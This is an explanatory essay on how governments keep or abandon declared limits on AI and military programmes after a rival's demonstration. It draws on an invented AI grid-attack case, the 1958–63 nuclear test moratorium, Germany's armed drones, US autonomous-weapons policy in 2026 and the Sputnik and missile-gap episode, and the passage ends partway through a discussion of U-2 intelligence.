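# Government restraint on AI programmes under domestic pressure after a rival's demonstration

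## A declared limit, a rival's demonstration and pressure at home

Governments sometimes announce that they will not acquire a weapon or technology within their reach. They may think it too dangerous or costly, or hope that other states will hold back if they do. When a rival shows that it has the weapon or technology, legislators, newspapers and officials ask why their own country does not, and the government has to decide whether to keep its word. India faced this problem in 1964, when China tested its first atomic bomb, and the United States faced a related one in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. The problem now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), where politicians and advisers in Washington and London have called both for national programmes and for bans.

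### An invented case and its terms

Suppose the defence minister of a middle power tells parliament that the country will neither build nor buy an AI system able to break into an electricity network and shut it down without a human operator. Two years later, a rival invites foreign journalists to watch such a system black out a replica of a city grid in forty minutes. Within a week, a newspaper reports that the country is "three years behind", the opposition tables a motion for a funded programme, and a third of the governing party's MPs sign it.

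The minister's statement is a *declared limit*, which is a public statement, rule or law that commits a government not to develop, fund or field a capability, or to do so only under conditions. The blackout is a *demonstration*, an event that shows, or seems to show, that a rival has a capability. The rival built the replica itself, so the blackout may not prove that it has the capability. Missile tests, satellite launches, AI model releases and attacks in war can also be demonstrations. The opposition wants a *capability programme*, an organised, state-funded effort to build a capability or buy it from firms. Its motion is a form of *domestic pressure*, which means demands for a programme from parties, legislators, the press, officials, scientists or voters. "Three years behind" is a *gap claim*, a public claim that the rival is ahead by a margin that endangers the country.

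The minister has options besides accepting or refusing. An ally's promise to answer any attack on the grid, or a government-funded civil scheme to repair it, would be a *substitute*, something that takes the place of the programme. A small "defensive research cell" that builds a weaker version of the same tool would be a *partial concession*, a smaller or differently labelled programme that relieves pressure while the limit formally stands. Training engineers and reserving computing time would be a *hedge*, work that shortens the time needed to build the capability if the country later decides to. If the cell grows until the country has the system, the result is an *override*, the abandonment of the limit, even though nobody withdrew the minister's statement. Hedges and partial concessions are hard to tell apart in practice, because the same ten engineers can do either job.

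### Four kinds of limit

A limit on research forbids even experiments and theory. It is the broadest limit and the hardest to check, because early work on a forbidden system looks much like ordinary science. A limit on building allows research but not construction. A limit on fielding allows construction but forbids putting the system into service, or attaches conditions to doing so. A limit on public spending stops state funding but not private funding.

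Real proposals often combine limits on research, building and fielding. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. The bill's definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause work on less extreme systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold (a limit on building) or deploy one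 not yet released (a limit on fielding). A further restriction on systems that could help to create superintelligence comes close to a limit on research. Both bills went to committee and are unlikely to pass.

By contrast, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requires certain weapons to pass an additional senior review before formal development and again before fielding, as DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, explained after the 2023 revision. Breaking Defense quoted an official that year as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive therefore sets a condition on these weapons, and it is a misreading to cite it as an American renunciation of autonomous weapons.

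The directive is also policy, not statute, so a president can have the Pentagon rewrite it. Donald Trump ordered an update in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026) and set a deadline of 90 days (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to warn of the risks of a rapid change and ask what would offset them if the revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile endorsed a draft defence bill that would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would hardly change the wording,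 but a later president would need Congress to remove it.

### What AI changes

Private firms build most AI capability, so a government that withholds public money may change very little. To stop construction, it has to regulate companies as well as instruct its own ministries. Governments can also buy from these firms instead of building, but that access can be withdrawn. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, in Computer Weekly, reports a British parliamentary committee's finding that American export controls on the newest models of the developer Anthropic had in effect shut out people who were not US citizens. Access to the latest models of its competitor OpenAI then narrowed to a small group of American organisations approved by the Trump administration. Britain already has a broad capability programme, the £1.1 billion plan described in SC Media UK's *Breaking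 Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*.

AI also has both civil and military uses. A model that helps an engineer find faults in grid software can help an attacker exploit them. A limit on a technique will also restrict hospitals and banks, while a limit on a use requires someone to monitor what people do with a general tool. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) expect a state project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) to be an exception, because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is hard to reconcile with a market in which commercial firms train the most capable models and sell access to them.

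Finally, a trained model is a set of files. Once its developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and thieves can steal files that the developer keeps private. A country may therefore end up with a capability that its government renounced. Unlike a missile test, demonstrating a lead by publishing a model also gives the capability to others.

### The argument for matching a rival

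The case that the invented minister hears from colleagues has four premises:

1. The rival has the capability.
2. The capability gives the rival an advantage.
3. We can match it.
4. Matching it leaves us safer than not matching it.

People who press for a programme seldom argue for all four. A gap claim covers only the first two, and the audience must supply the rest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, since 2022, policymakers and industry leaders have increasingly presented AI as a zero-sum contest between nations in order to resist regulation at home. Demands for a programme can also be direct. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple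 Risk of an AI Race*. These authors use AGI to mean AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

Showing that the rival has the capability requires evidence of how the system performs under conditions the rival did not choose: how often it works, against what defences, at what cost, and whether the rival has one copy or a force that uses it daily. Such evidence is poor for AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. In the invented case, an engineer who knows how closely the replica resembles a working grid would be more useful than any number of journalists.

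To show that it has an advantage, the government has to say over whom, for how long and despite which countermeasures. Katzke and Futerman argue that for a lead in superintelligence to be militarily decisive, the leap in capability would have to be extremely rapid or discontinuous, since with gradual gains other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. The technology would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Both conditions are in doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Katzke and Futerman add that with AGI, the gain might go to the state that spreads the technology through its economy rather than the one that had it first.

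Whether the country can match the rival depends on chips, electricity, engineers, money and time, and on whether domestic firms will do the work. This premise is in tension with the previous one. If being first is decisive, a country that starts three years late may spend a great deal and still lose. Otherwise, it has time to catch up and less reason to hurry. The case for a crash programme therefore requires the rival's lead to be large enough to be dangerous but small enough to close, and advocates should be able to estimate that lead.

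The last premise compares two futures, and each has to include the rival's reply. The case for matching starts from the insecurity of states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, observe that threats can appear unexpectedly and help from others is uncertain, so states try to preserve their relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts this into a formula. A country's security is

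*U* = *m*(own) − ψ × *m*(rival),

where *m* is the capability of each side's AI and ψ, a number above zero, is the weight of the rival's capability. Take ψ as 1 and let both sides start at 10, so that security is 0. If one side pauses at 10 while the other goes on to 14, the side that paused falls to −4. If it matches, it returns to 0, where it began. The paper treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and concludes that both end up with less safety than would be best for the world. Even on this model, then, matching repairs a relative loss and leaves everyone in a more dangerous place. The formula itself contains no term for accidents, war or loss of control over the system, and a government that relied on it alone would have assumed the fourth premise, not shown it.

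Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that states are rational and well informed, and conclude that a race would then invite pre-emptive attack, raise the risk of losing control of the system and concentrate power at home. The choice of game matters a great deal while the rival's intentions remain uncertain, because in a trust dilemma a way to check each other's conduct could keep both sides out of the race. It matters less once a government is certain that its rival is racing, since holding back alone is then the worst outcome in both games. The reasoning concerns superintelligence and applies only weakly to something like a tool for attacking power grids.

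The danger of war is uncertain too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the pressure to match a rival's demonstrated capability as familiar, but calls it a harder question whether the resulting race makes war between great powers more likely. Opponents of a programme need evidence on this point just as its advocates do.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. A minister who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 40% chance. That would be weak grounds for a programme, but it might well justify a hedge, since the consequences of being wrong could be serious.

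### Two tables at once

A government that has worked through the argument still needs other people's support. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader's position as a two-level game. The leader faces foreign governments at one table, and party figures, legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers at the other. A move that is rational at one table may be impolitic at the other. A dissatisfied foreign government can upset the negotiation, and dissatisfied supporters can remove the leader from office.

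Putnam's central concept is the *win-set*, the set of all international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a simple vote for or against. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. He uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs to take effect, such as a two-thirds vote in the US Senate or, as in Japan over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the assent of the military. A small win-set helps a leader to bargain, because "I could never get it accepted at home" is then believable. It also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader promises in good faith but cannot deliver because people at home refuse. Strong discipline in the governing party makes the win-set larger.

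The model needs some adjustment because a declared limit may have no foreign signatory. Those at the domestic table vote on the limit repeatedly, through budgets, motions and party meetings, and a demonstration makes them expect to lose more through restraint. The foreign table still matters, because the invented minister may need the ally's guarantee to quiet the party, and can truthfully tell the ally that the limit will fall without one. But the rival can also see the party's revolt, and has less reason to hold back in return if it expects the limit to collapse. Putnam also warns that a leader who talks of a "missile gap" to look firm abroad may irreversibly harden opinion at home, making a later compromise impossible to ratify.

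Putnam observes that in arms talks, people at home usually want the same thing but differ over how much to risk for it, so hawks make agreement harder. AI politics in 2026 looks more mixed. In Britain, the committee that described the American restrictions also pressed the government for a strategy to obtain sovereign AI capability (UK Parliament, *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and that the government declined. On Putnam's account, such divisions can make an international agreement easier, because each government may find allies in the other's country.

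*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses new archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's model. Putnam first assumes that the negotiator has no policy preferences, then relaxes this assumption. The assumption would mislead here, since a leader who has declared a limit may well believe in it and may use political capital to keep it.

### The order of the work

The tasks for an official advising on restraint come in a rough order. The government first writes the limit, if possible before any rival has moved, and decides whether it covers research, building, deployment or spending, and whether buying a system counts. After a rival's demonstration, analysts assess what the rival has actually shown. The government then identifies who is pressing for a programme and why, because a general who wants a budget and a voter who wants protection will not settle for the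 same thing. It can then try to win over its party and the legislature. It also has to delay the decision long enough to test whether the country can match the rival and would be safer for doing so. Substitutes and partial concessions come last, because a government that offers them earlier does not yet know whom they have to satisfy.

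## Writing a limit that says what happens if a rival moves first

The invented defence minister's statement had no exceptions or expiry date, and the minister did not explain what the government would do if another state built a system for shutting down power grids. After the rival causes a blackout, the opposition can argue that circumstances have changed, and the minister cannot point to any record that the government expected this and chose the limit anyway. A government that wants a better answer has to put it on record before a rival acts.

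### Choices in drafting

Drafters first decide what to forbid. A limit on a use, such as attacking a civilian grid, allows ordinary research, but a government may be able to begin the forbidden use just by changing a procedure. Just Security describes drones from the American firm Anduril that can recognise and track targets and could plausibly count as autonomous weapons. According to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack, but an army could drop that step without buying anything new.

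A limit on a type of system has to define the type, and real operations soon test the definition. US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks separately. The minister's phrase "without a human operator" has a similar weakness, since a system that needs someone to press one key would comply.

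The limit also needs a legal form. A minister can announce it in a speech or memo in a day, but officials may treat it as advice. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI in a memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the director of the review, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction, and the group that helps teach the principles had filled only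 three of its ten posts.

A statute is harder to repeal, and auditors can hold officials to it. But it is slow to pass, and a bad definition may stay in force for years because the legislature has other business. A treaty can also bind the rival if the rival signs. A voluntary text, such as the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, is quicker to agree on because nobody can enforce it.

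The clause about the rival is the hardest. A government can promise restraint whatever others do. That promise is easy to understand, and no foreign state can end it by staging a test, but a leader who later changes course has to break it openly. The government can instead let the limit lapse once a rival has the capability, which reassures critics at home and gives the rival a reason to hold back. The danger is that the rival, or whichever agency interprets the evidence, then decides when the limit ends. If any demonstration were enough, the minister's limit would have ended on the day of the replica blackout, before anyone knew whether the system worked on a real grid.

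A limit can also require the government to reconsider it if a rival advances. The government then has to assess the advance and report by a fixed date, and the limit stays in force in the meantime. This works only if people at home are willing to wait for the report. Some governments prefer a vague qualifier, as India's did with the words "at present", but then nobody knows what would end the restraint.

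Drafters must also decide who may change the limit. If a minister can change it alone, the government can respond quickly in an emergency, but a later minister who opposes the limit can also remove it quickly. Requiring a parliamentary vote makes it harder to override the limit quietly, but this helps only while parliament supports restraint. In the invented case, a third of the governing party's MPs have signed the opposition's motion, so leaving the decision to the minister alone might be safer.

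Finally, there is the date. If a limit expires unless somebody renews it, its defenders have to win the argument every time. If it stands until somebody changes it, its critics do. A scheduled review lets a government avoid deciding in the week of a demonstration, because it can point to a time when it will decide. Frequent reviews, however, give opponents regular chances to loosen the text, while rare ones leave old definitions in force. The minister might have written:

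> The government will not build or buy software designed to shut down a civilian electricity supply, whether or not a person approves each attack. Research on defending grids may continue. If the intelligence assessment staff find that another state can use such software to shut down a working, defended grid, the government will report to parliament within 90 days. The limit stands unless parliament votes to change it.

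This version would not have lapsed after the replica blackout. It still depends on the assessment staff being honest, and 90 days may be less time than the analysts need but longer than a frightened public will wait.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1963

In 1958, the United States made a promise with an explicit clause about its rival. President Dwight Eisenhower had already offered to suspend nuclear tests for up to two years as part of a wider disarmament agreement, in his *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension* (1957). According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later observed that the government could forgo tests for two years at its own discretion, whereas changing its agreed disarmament proposals meant negotiating with allies. In an attached draft,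 which he did not issue, Eisenhower would have announced that he did not intend to authorise tests for two years after that summer's series in the Pacific.

Eisenhower chose a conditional promise instead. On 22 August 1958, after Western and Soviet-bloc scientists had met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests, he offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He was prepared to extend the suspension year by year if wider arms control was making progress and an inspection system, which did not yet exist, was working. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, he explained that a suspension was not in itself a disarmament measure and would matter only if it led to more substantial agreements.

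The Soviet Union met the condition almost at once, testing on 1 and 3 November after talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower quoted his own condition and made the Soviet tests public. He considered the United States released from its offer but continued the suspension for the time being, and the Soviet Union then stopped testing as well. The condition allowed him to resume testing but did not require it, whereas an automatic lapse would have ended the moratorium in its first week.

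*Time* reported in the autumn of 1959 that Americans had barely debated the moratorium in public for a year. Then Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television for resuming tests. The technical talks on detection were also going badly. Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, telegraphed the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that foolproof detection was impossible and that the country should resume testing, according to a document list in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

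Eisenhower let the moratorium expire on 31 December 1959, after one extension, without ordering any tests. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. He also said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The day after the statement, an official, Bankhardt (1959), was drafting a reply to people who had asked how ready the country was to test and how it was improving that readiness.

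Eisenhower gave up little by adopting the new formula, and he ordered no tests in his last year in office. But the formula left open what would justify resuming them. A condition also has to specify whose conduct counts, which the Soviet promise did not do clearly. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later cited French tests when it resumed its own.

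John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and hoped for a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the weapons laboratories and members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed him to resume testing. They argued that the Soviet Union might be testing secretly underground, which the instruments of the time could not rule out. Respondents to a Gallup poll in July 1961 favoured resuming tests by about two to one. Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to review the question. The panel found no proof of secret Soviet tests and no urgent need for American ones, so he waited. He also knew that whichever country tested first would be blamed abroad.

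The Soviet government announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and set off its first explosion on 1 September. Nikita Khrushchev had told his scientists of the decision in July, while the Geneva talks were still going on. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on 3 September by offering to give up atmospheric tests without requiring inspections. Soviet testing continued, and two days later Kennedy ordered underground tests, which produce little fallout. The first took place on 15 September. That autumn the Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever.

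American atmospheric tests took much longer to resume. On 2 March 1962 Kennedy announced that they would begin in late April unless the Soviet Union first agreed to a treaty, and the Pacific series started on 25 April. He acknowledged that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains in weapons design but believed the United States was still ahead, and he ruled out another moratorium without inspection. The eight-month delay was partly deliberation and partly preparation, because the United States had been free to resume testing before it was ready to do so.

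The harm the moratorium did to the United States is hard to estimate. Both countries had stopped testing for almost three years, and the United States had run many more tests before the pause. The Soviet Union gained from preparing in secret. Only the United States had accepted a duty to give notice, so that duty could not prevent the Soviet preparations.

The treaty of August 1963 was narrower. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. This removed the dispute over inspections, because each side could detect the forbidden tests from a distance. A rival's move does not end the treaty automatically, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. To win over the Joint Chiefs and doubtful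 senators, Kennedy promised an active underground programme, well-funded laboratories, better detection and continued readiness to test in the atmosphere. With these safeguards in place, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The drawback was that weapons development continued underground for decades.

### Germany's armed drones

Germany's 2018 limit on fielding armed drones depended on its own deliberation and set no condition about what other armies did. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to lease Heron TP drones from Israel. The drones could carry weapons, but the Bundestag, the German parliament, would decide separately whether to arm them, after a full examination of the legal and ethical questions.

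The defence ministry opened a public debate in May 2020, and the Bundestag's defence committee heard experts that October. In December the SPD refused to agree to armed drones. Its co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans saw only a thin line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick, and the party's leaders wanted more public debate. The SPD's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, disagreed and gave up the post.

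The coalition agreement had not specified how much debate was enough or who could declare it finished. This helped opponents of armed drones, who could refuse the weapons without renouncing them for good. Supporters could fairly complain that they had no way to meet the condition. They could also point to that autumn's war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan had used drones to destroy Armenian tanks and artillery, but this demonstration did not persuade the SPD's leaders.

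In 2021 the Greens' party conference voted by a handful of votes to accept armed drones under conditions. After the September election, the SPD formed a coalition with the Greens and the Free Democrats, who already supported arming the drones. That November, the three parties agreed to allow armed drones under binding rules, chiefly to protect soldiers abroad, and rejected lethal weapons wholly beyond human control. This let the SPD drop its objection to drones with a human pilot while keeping a narrower limit on autonomous weapons.

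Russia invaded Ukraine three months later. In April 2022 the Bundestag's budget committee approved about €150 million to arm the drones. The parties had agreed on the principle before the invasion, and the new coalition and the argument about protecting soldiers probably mattered more to the decision. The invasion certainly made the vote easier and may have brought it forward. The override was open, and parliament took the final decision, as the limit required.

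### Limits on military AI in 2026

The most categorical promises concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The joint position does not define control and includes no means of verification or procedure for amendment, so either government could stop repeating it. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition.

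A firmer American rule lasted less than two years. The framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from actions critical to nuclear decisions. In June 2026, Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". The published replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a new governance policy and a classified annex. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would restore a ban in statute, forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but not for nuclear targeting.

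Japan's defence ministry set its limit at an earlier stage, development, in its June 2025 guidelines on AI in defence equipment. Officials classify projects by risk and review their legality, and the ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Like the Pentagon's memo on responsible AI, these are administrative guidelines, which the ministry can rewrite. They include no rule for what happens if another state fields such a weapon.

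The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has the most elaborate procedure. It replaced the 2012 edition, growing from 15 pages to 24 and adding a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in Pentagon policy. Cyber weapons are exempt from the review, so an American version of the invented system for attacking power grids would not need one under this directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played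 an active part in the use of armed drones.

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first edition, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that no weapon had yet required the special senior review. A Pentagon expert indicated in 2023 that the review process had begun but called the details classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders cannot tell whether the early lack of reviews means that the directive deterred developers, that nobody had a suitable weapon, or that exemptions covered everything developers wanted to build.

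One clause of the directive could apply after a rival's advance. It lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A rival's new weapon might well create such a need, but the text does not specify when. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the system and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The report comes after the decision, so Congress can object to a waiver but cannot block it in advance.

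Trump's June 2026 order required a review every year, not just a single update. The first deadline fell in early September, NOTUS reported, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it. There is a case for annual review because the definitions are ageing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that they should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. But the order ties the update to a policy of faster adoption and fewer barriers to deployment. It also criticises competitors for using military AI with little regard for human oversight. That is a reason to revise the rules, but the order sets no threshold for relaxing them.

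The Senate committee's bill, which would also write the review process into law, ran into disputes about other matters. A motion to begin debate failed in the Senate by 50 votes to 46 in July, as MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democratic leaders objected to military action involving Iran and to the overall level of spending. Supporters of the limit may do better in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the bill that supplied most of the committee's wording, is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

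According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon intends to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, and the officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not legislate. The directive and its reviews still apply to the weapons the command would use, but the command would have an interest in how the directive is next revised.

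Of these texts, a Pentagon targeting manual comes closest to stating what should follow from a rival's advance. The Pentagon revised the manual in April 2026 but did not publish it, and Bloomberg News obtained a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report, quotes the manual as saying that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The manual also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

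An adversary may already have made such an advance. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. If that is true, an official could cite the doctrine to support an American equivalent. The reported passage does not specify how well the Russian drone would have to work, or who would have to confirm that it did.

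## Establishing what the rival has shown: Sputnik and the missile gap

The redrafted limit in the invented case gives the government 90 days to report on a rival that can shut down a working, defended grid. Before that clause applies, the intelligence assessment staff have to find out whether the rival has shown this ability or only claimed it, and whether its forces could use the software outside a replica. They also have to estimate how many grids it could attack at once, and by what date. The minister then decides how much of their findings to publish, since a reassuring report will not win over MPs if it stays secret.

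The United States faced the same questions after 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit. The country was already developing several types of missile, and President Eisenhower's restraint concerned money and pace. The Pentagon was preparing its next budget under a ceiling of $38 billion, and he refused to treat the American satellite, a separate scientific project, as part of a race. His critics wanted larger and faster missile and satellite programmes.

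### What the launch proved

Sputnik alarmed people mainly because of the rocket that carried it. On 26 August the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Many Americans reasoned that a rocket able to put a satellite in orbit could also hit an American city.

In *The President's News Conference* of 9 October, Eisenhower (1957) tried to separate what the Soviet Union had shown from what it had claimed. He accepted that the launch proved the Soviet Union had very powerful rockets. But the Soviet announcement said only that the missile had landed in the target area, and a government can make a target area any size it likes. Until Americans knew how accurate the missiles were, he said, they knew "nothing at all about their usefulness in warfare". He would not give an estimate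 of the Soviet claim, and said the satellite itself raised his apprehensions "not one iota".

Eisenhower was right to doubt that Sputnik showed the Soviets had a usable weapon. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024) reports that Soviet warheads were still too large for the rocket's nose cone and that Soviet guidance lagged behind American guidance. But Eisenhower and his advisers did not know this in October 1957. They could fairly say that the Soviets had not demonstrated a usable weapon, but they could not rule out that one existed.

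Eisenhower's answer did little for him politically. He also told the reporters that he wished the United States were further ahead, and the next day's coverage was unfavourable. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary, had already called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and blamed the administration's spending cuts. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his party in January that the winner of the race for space would have "total control over the earth". Some Republicans joined in, including Senator Styles Bridges, who wanted Americans to worry less about "the height of the tailfin on the car" and prepare for sacrifice.

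Voters seem to have been calmer than senators. A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson found that 40% of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought and 80% believed the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Eisenhower's approval in the Gallup poll did fall from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but the economy was weak and he had just sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock. Robinson concluded that Sputnik had not further reduced Eisenhower's support.

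### The Gaither report

A secret report then gave the critics much better material. In April 1957 Eisenhower had asked for a study of a $40 billion plan for blast and fallout shelters. The panel, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, widened the study to cover all of American nuclear defence. More than ninety people, including advisers and staff, took part. The panel reported to the National Security Council on 7 November, days after the launch of a second, much heavier Sputnik.

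The Security Resources Panel (1957), known as the Gaither committee, believed that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It worried most about the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, which a surprise attack might destroy on the ground. The panel wanted SAC to get its bombers into the air faster, disperse them and build shelters for them. It also wanted to raise the planned initial missile force from 80 to 600 ICBMs and from 60 to 240 intermediate-range missiles.

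The full programme would have cost $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years, according to *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* (Gwertzman, 1973), which appeared when the government published the text. The panel's highest-ranked measures alone would have added about $2.8 billion to the Pentagon's budget in the first year.

The panel conceded in a footnote that none of its figures for Soviet forces could be known precisely, although it thought their approximate size was well established. The historian David Snead has objected that the panel never considered how likely Soviet leaders were to risk an attack. Even so, not all of the panel's proposals depended on its forecast. Getting bombers off the ground sooner was a sensible precaution whether the Soviet Union was about to have ten missiles or 500. Ordering 600 ICBMs made sense only if the higher figure was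 roughly right, and many of them would have been liquid-fuelled models that the solid-fuelled Minuteman was expected to make obsolete.

In December the *Washington Post* published a summary of the panel's report, writing that the panel saw the country "in the gravest danger in its history". Eisenhower refused to release the report, so the public learned the panel's conclusions but could not examine its evidence.

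### What the president knew and would not disclose

Eisenhower had a source he could not mention, the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) recounts that a U-2 photographed the ICBM test site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, from a distance on 5 August 1957, and that another flew directly over it two days after the Soviet Union announced its missile test.

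Historians differ over how much Eisenhower learned from these U-2 flights. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, they showed that the Soviet Union was still in the early stages of testing and had made no preparations to deploy ICBMs. Bird and Bird, who both worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), are more cautious. They say the photographs covered the test centres well but missed most of the places where missiles might be deployed, and did not settle how many the Soviet Union had. The cautious account fits better with what the intelligence agencies wrote at the time. In November 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. They would probably not have made that forecast if the U-2 photographs had already ruled out such a force.

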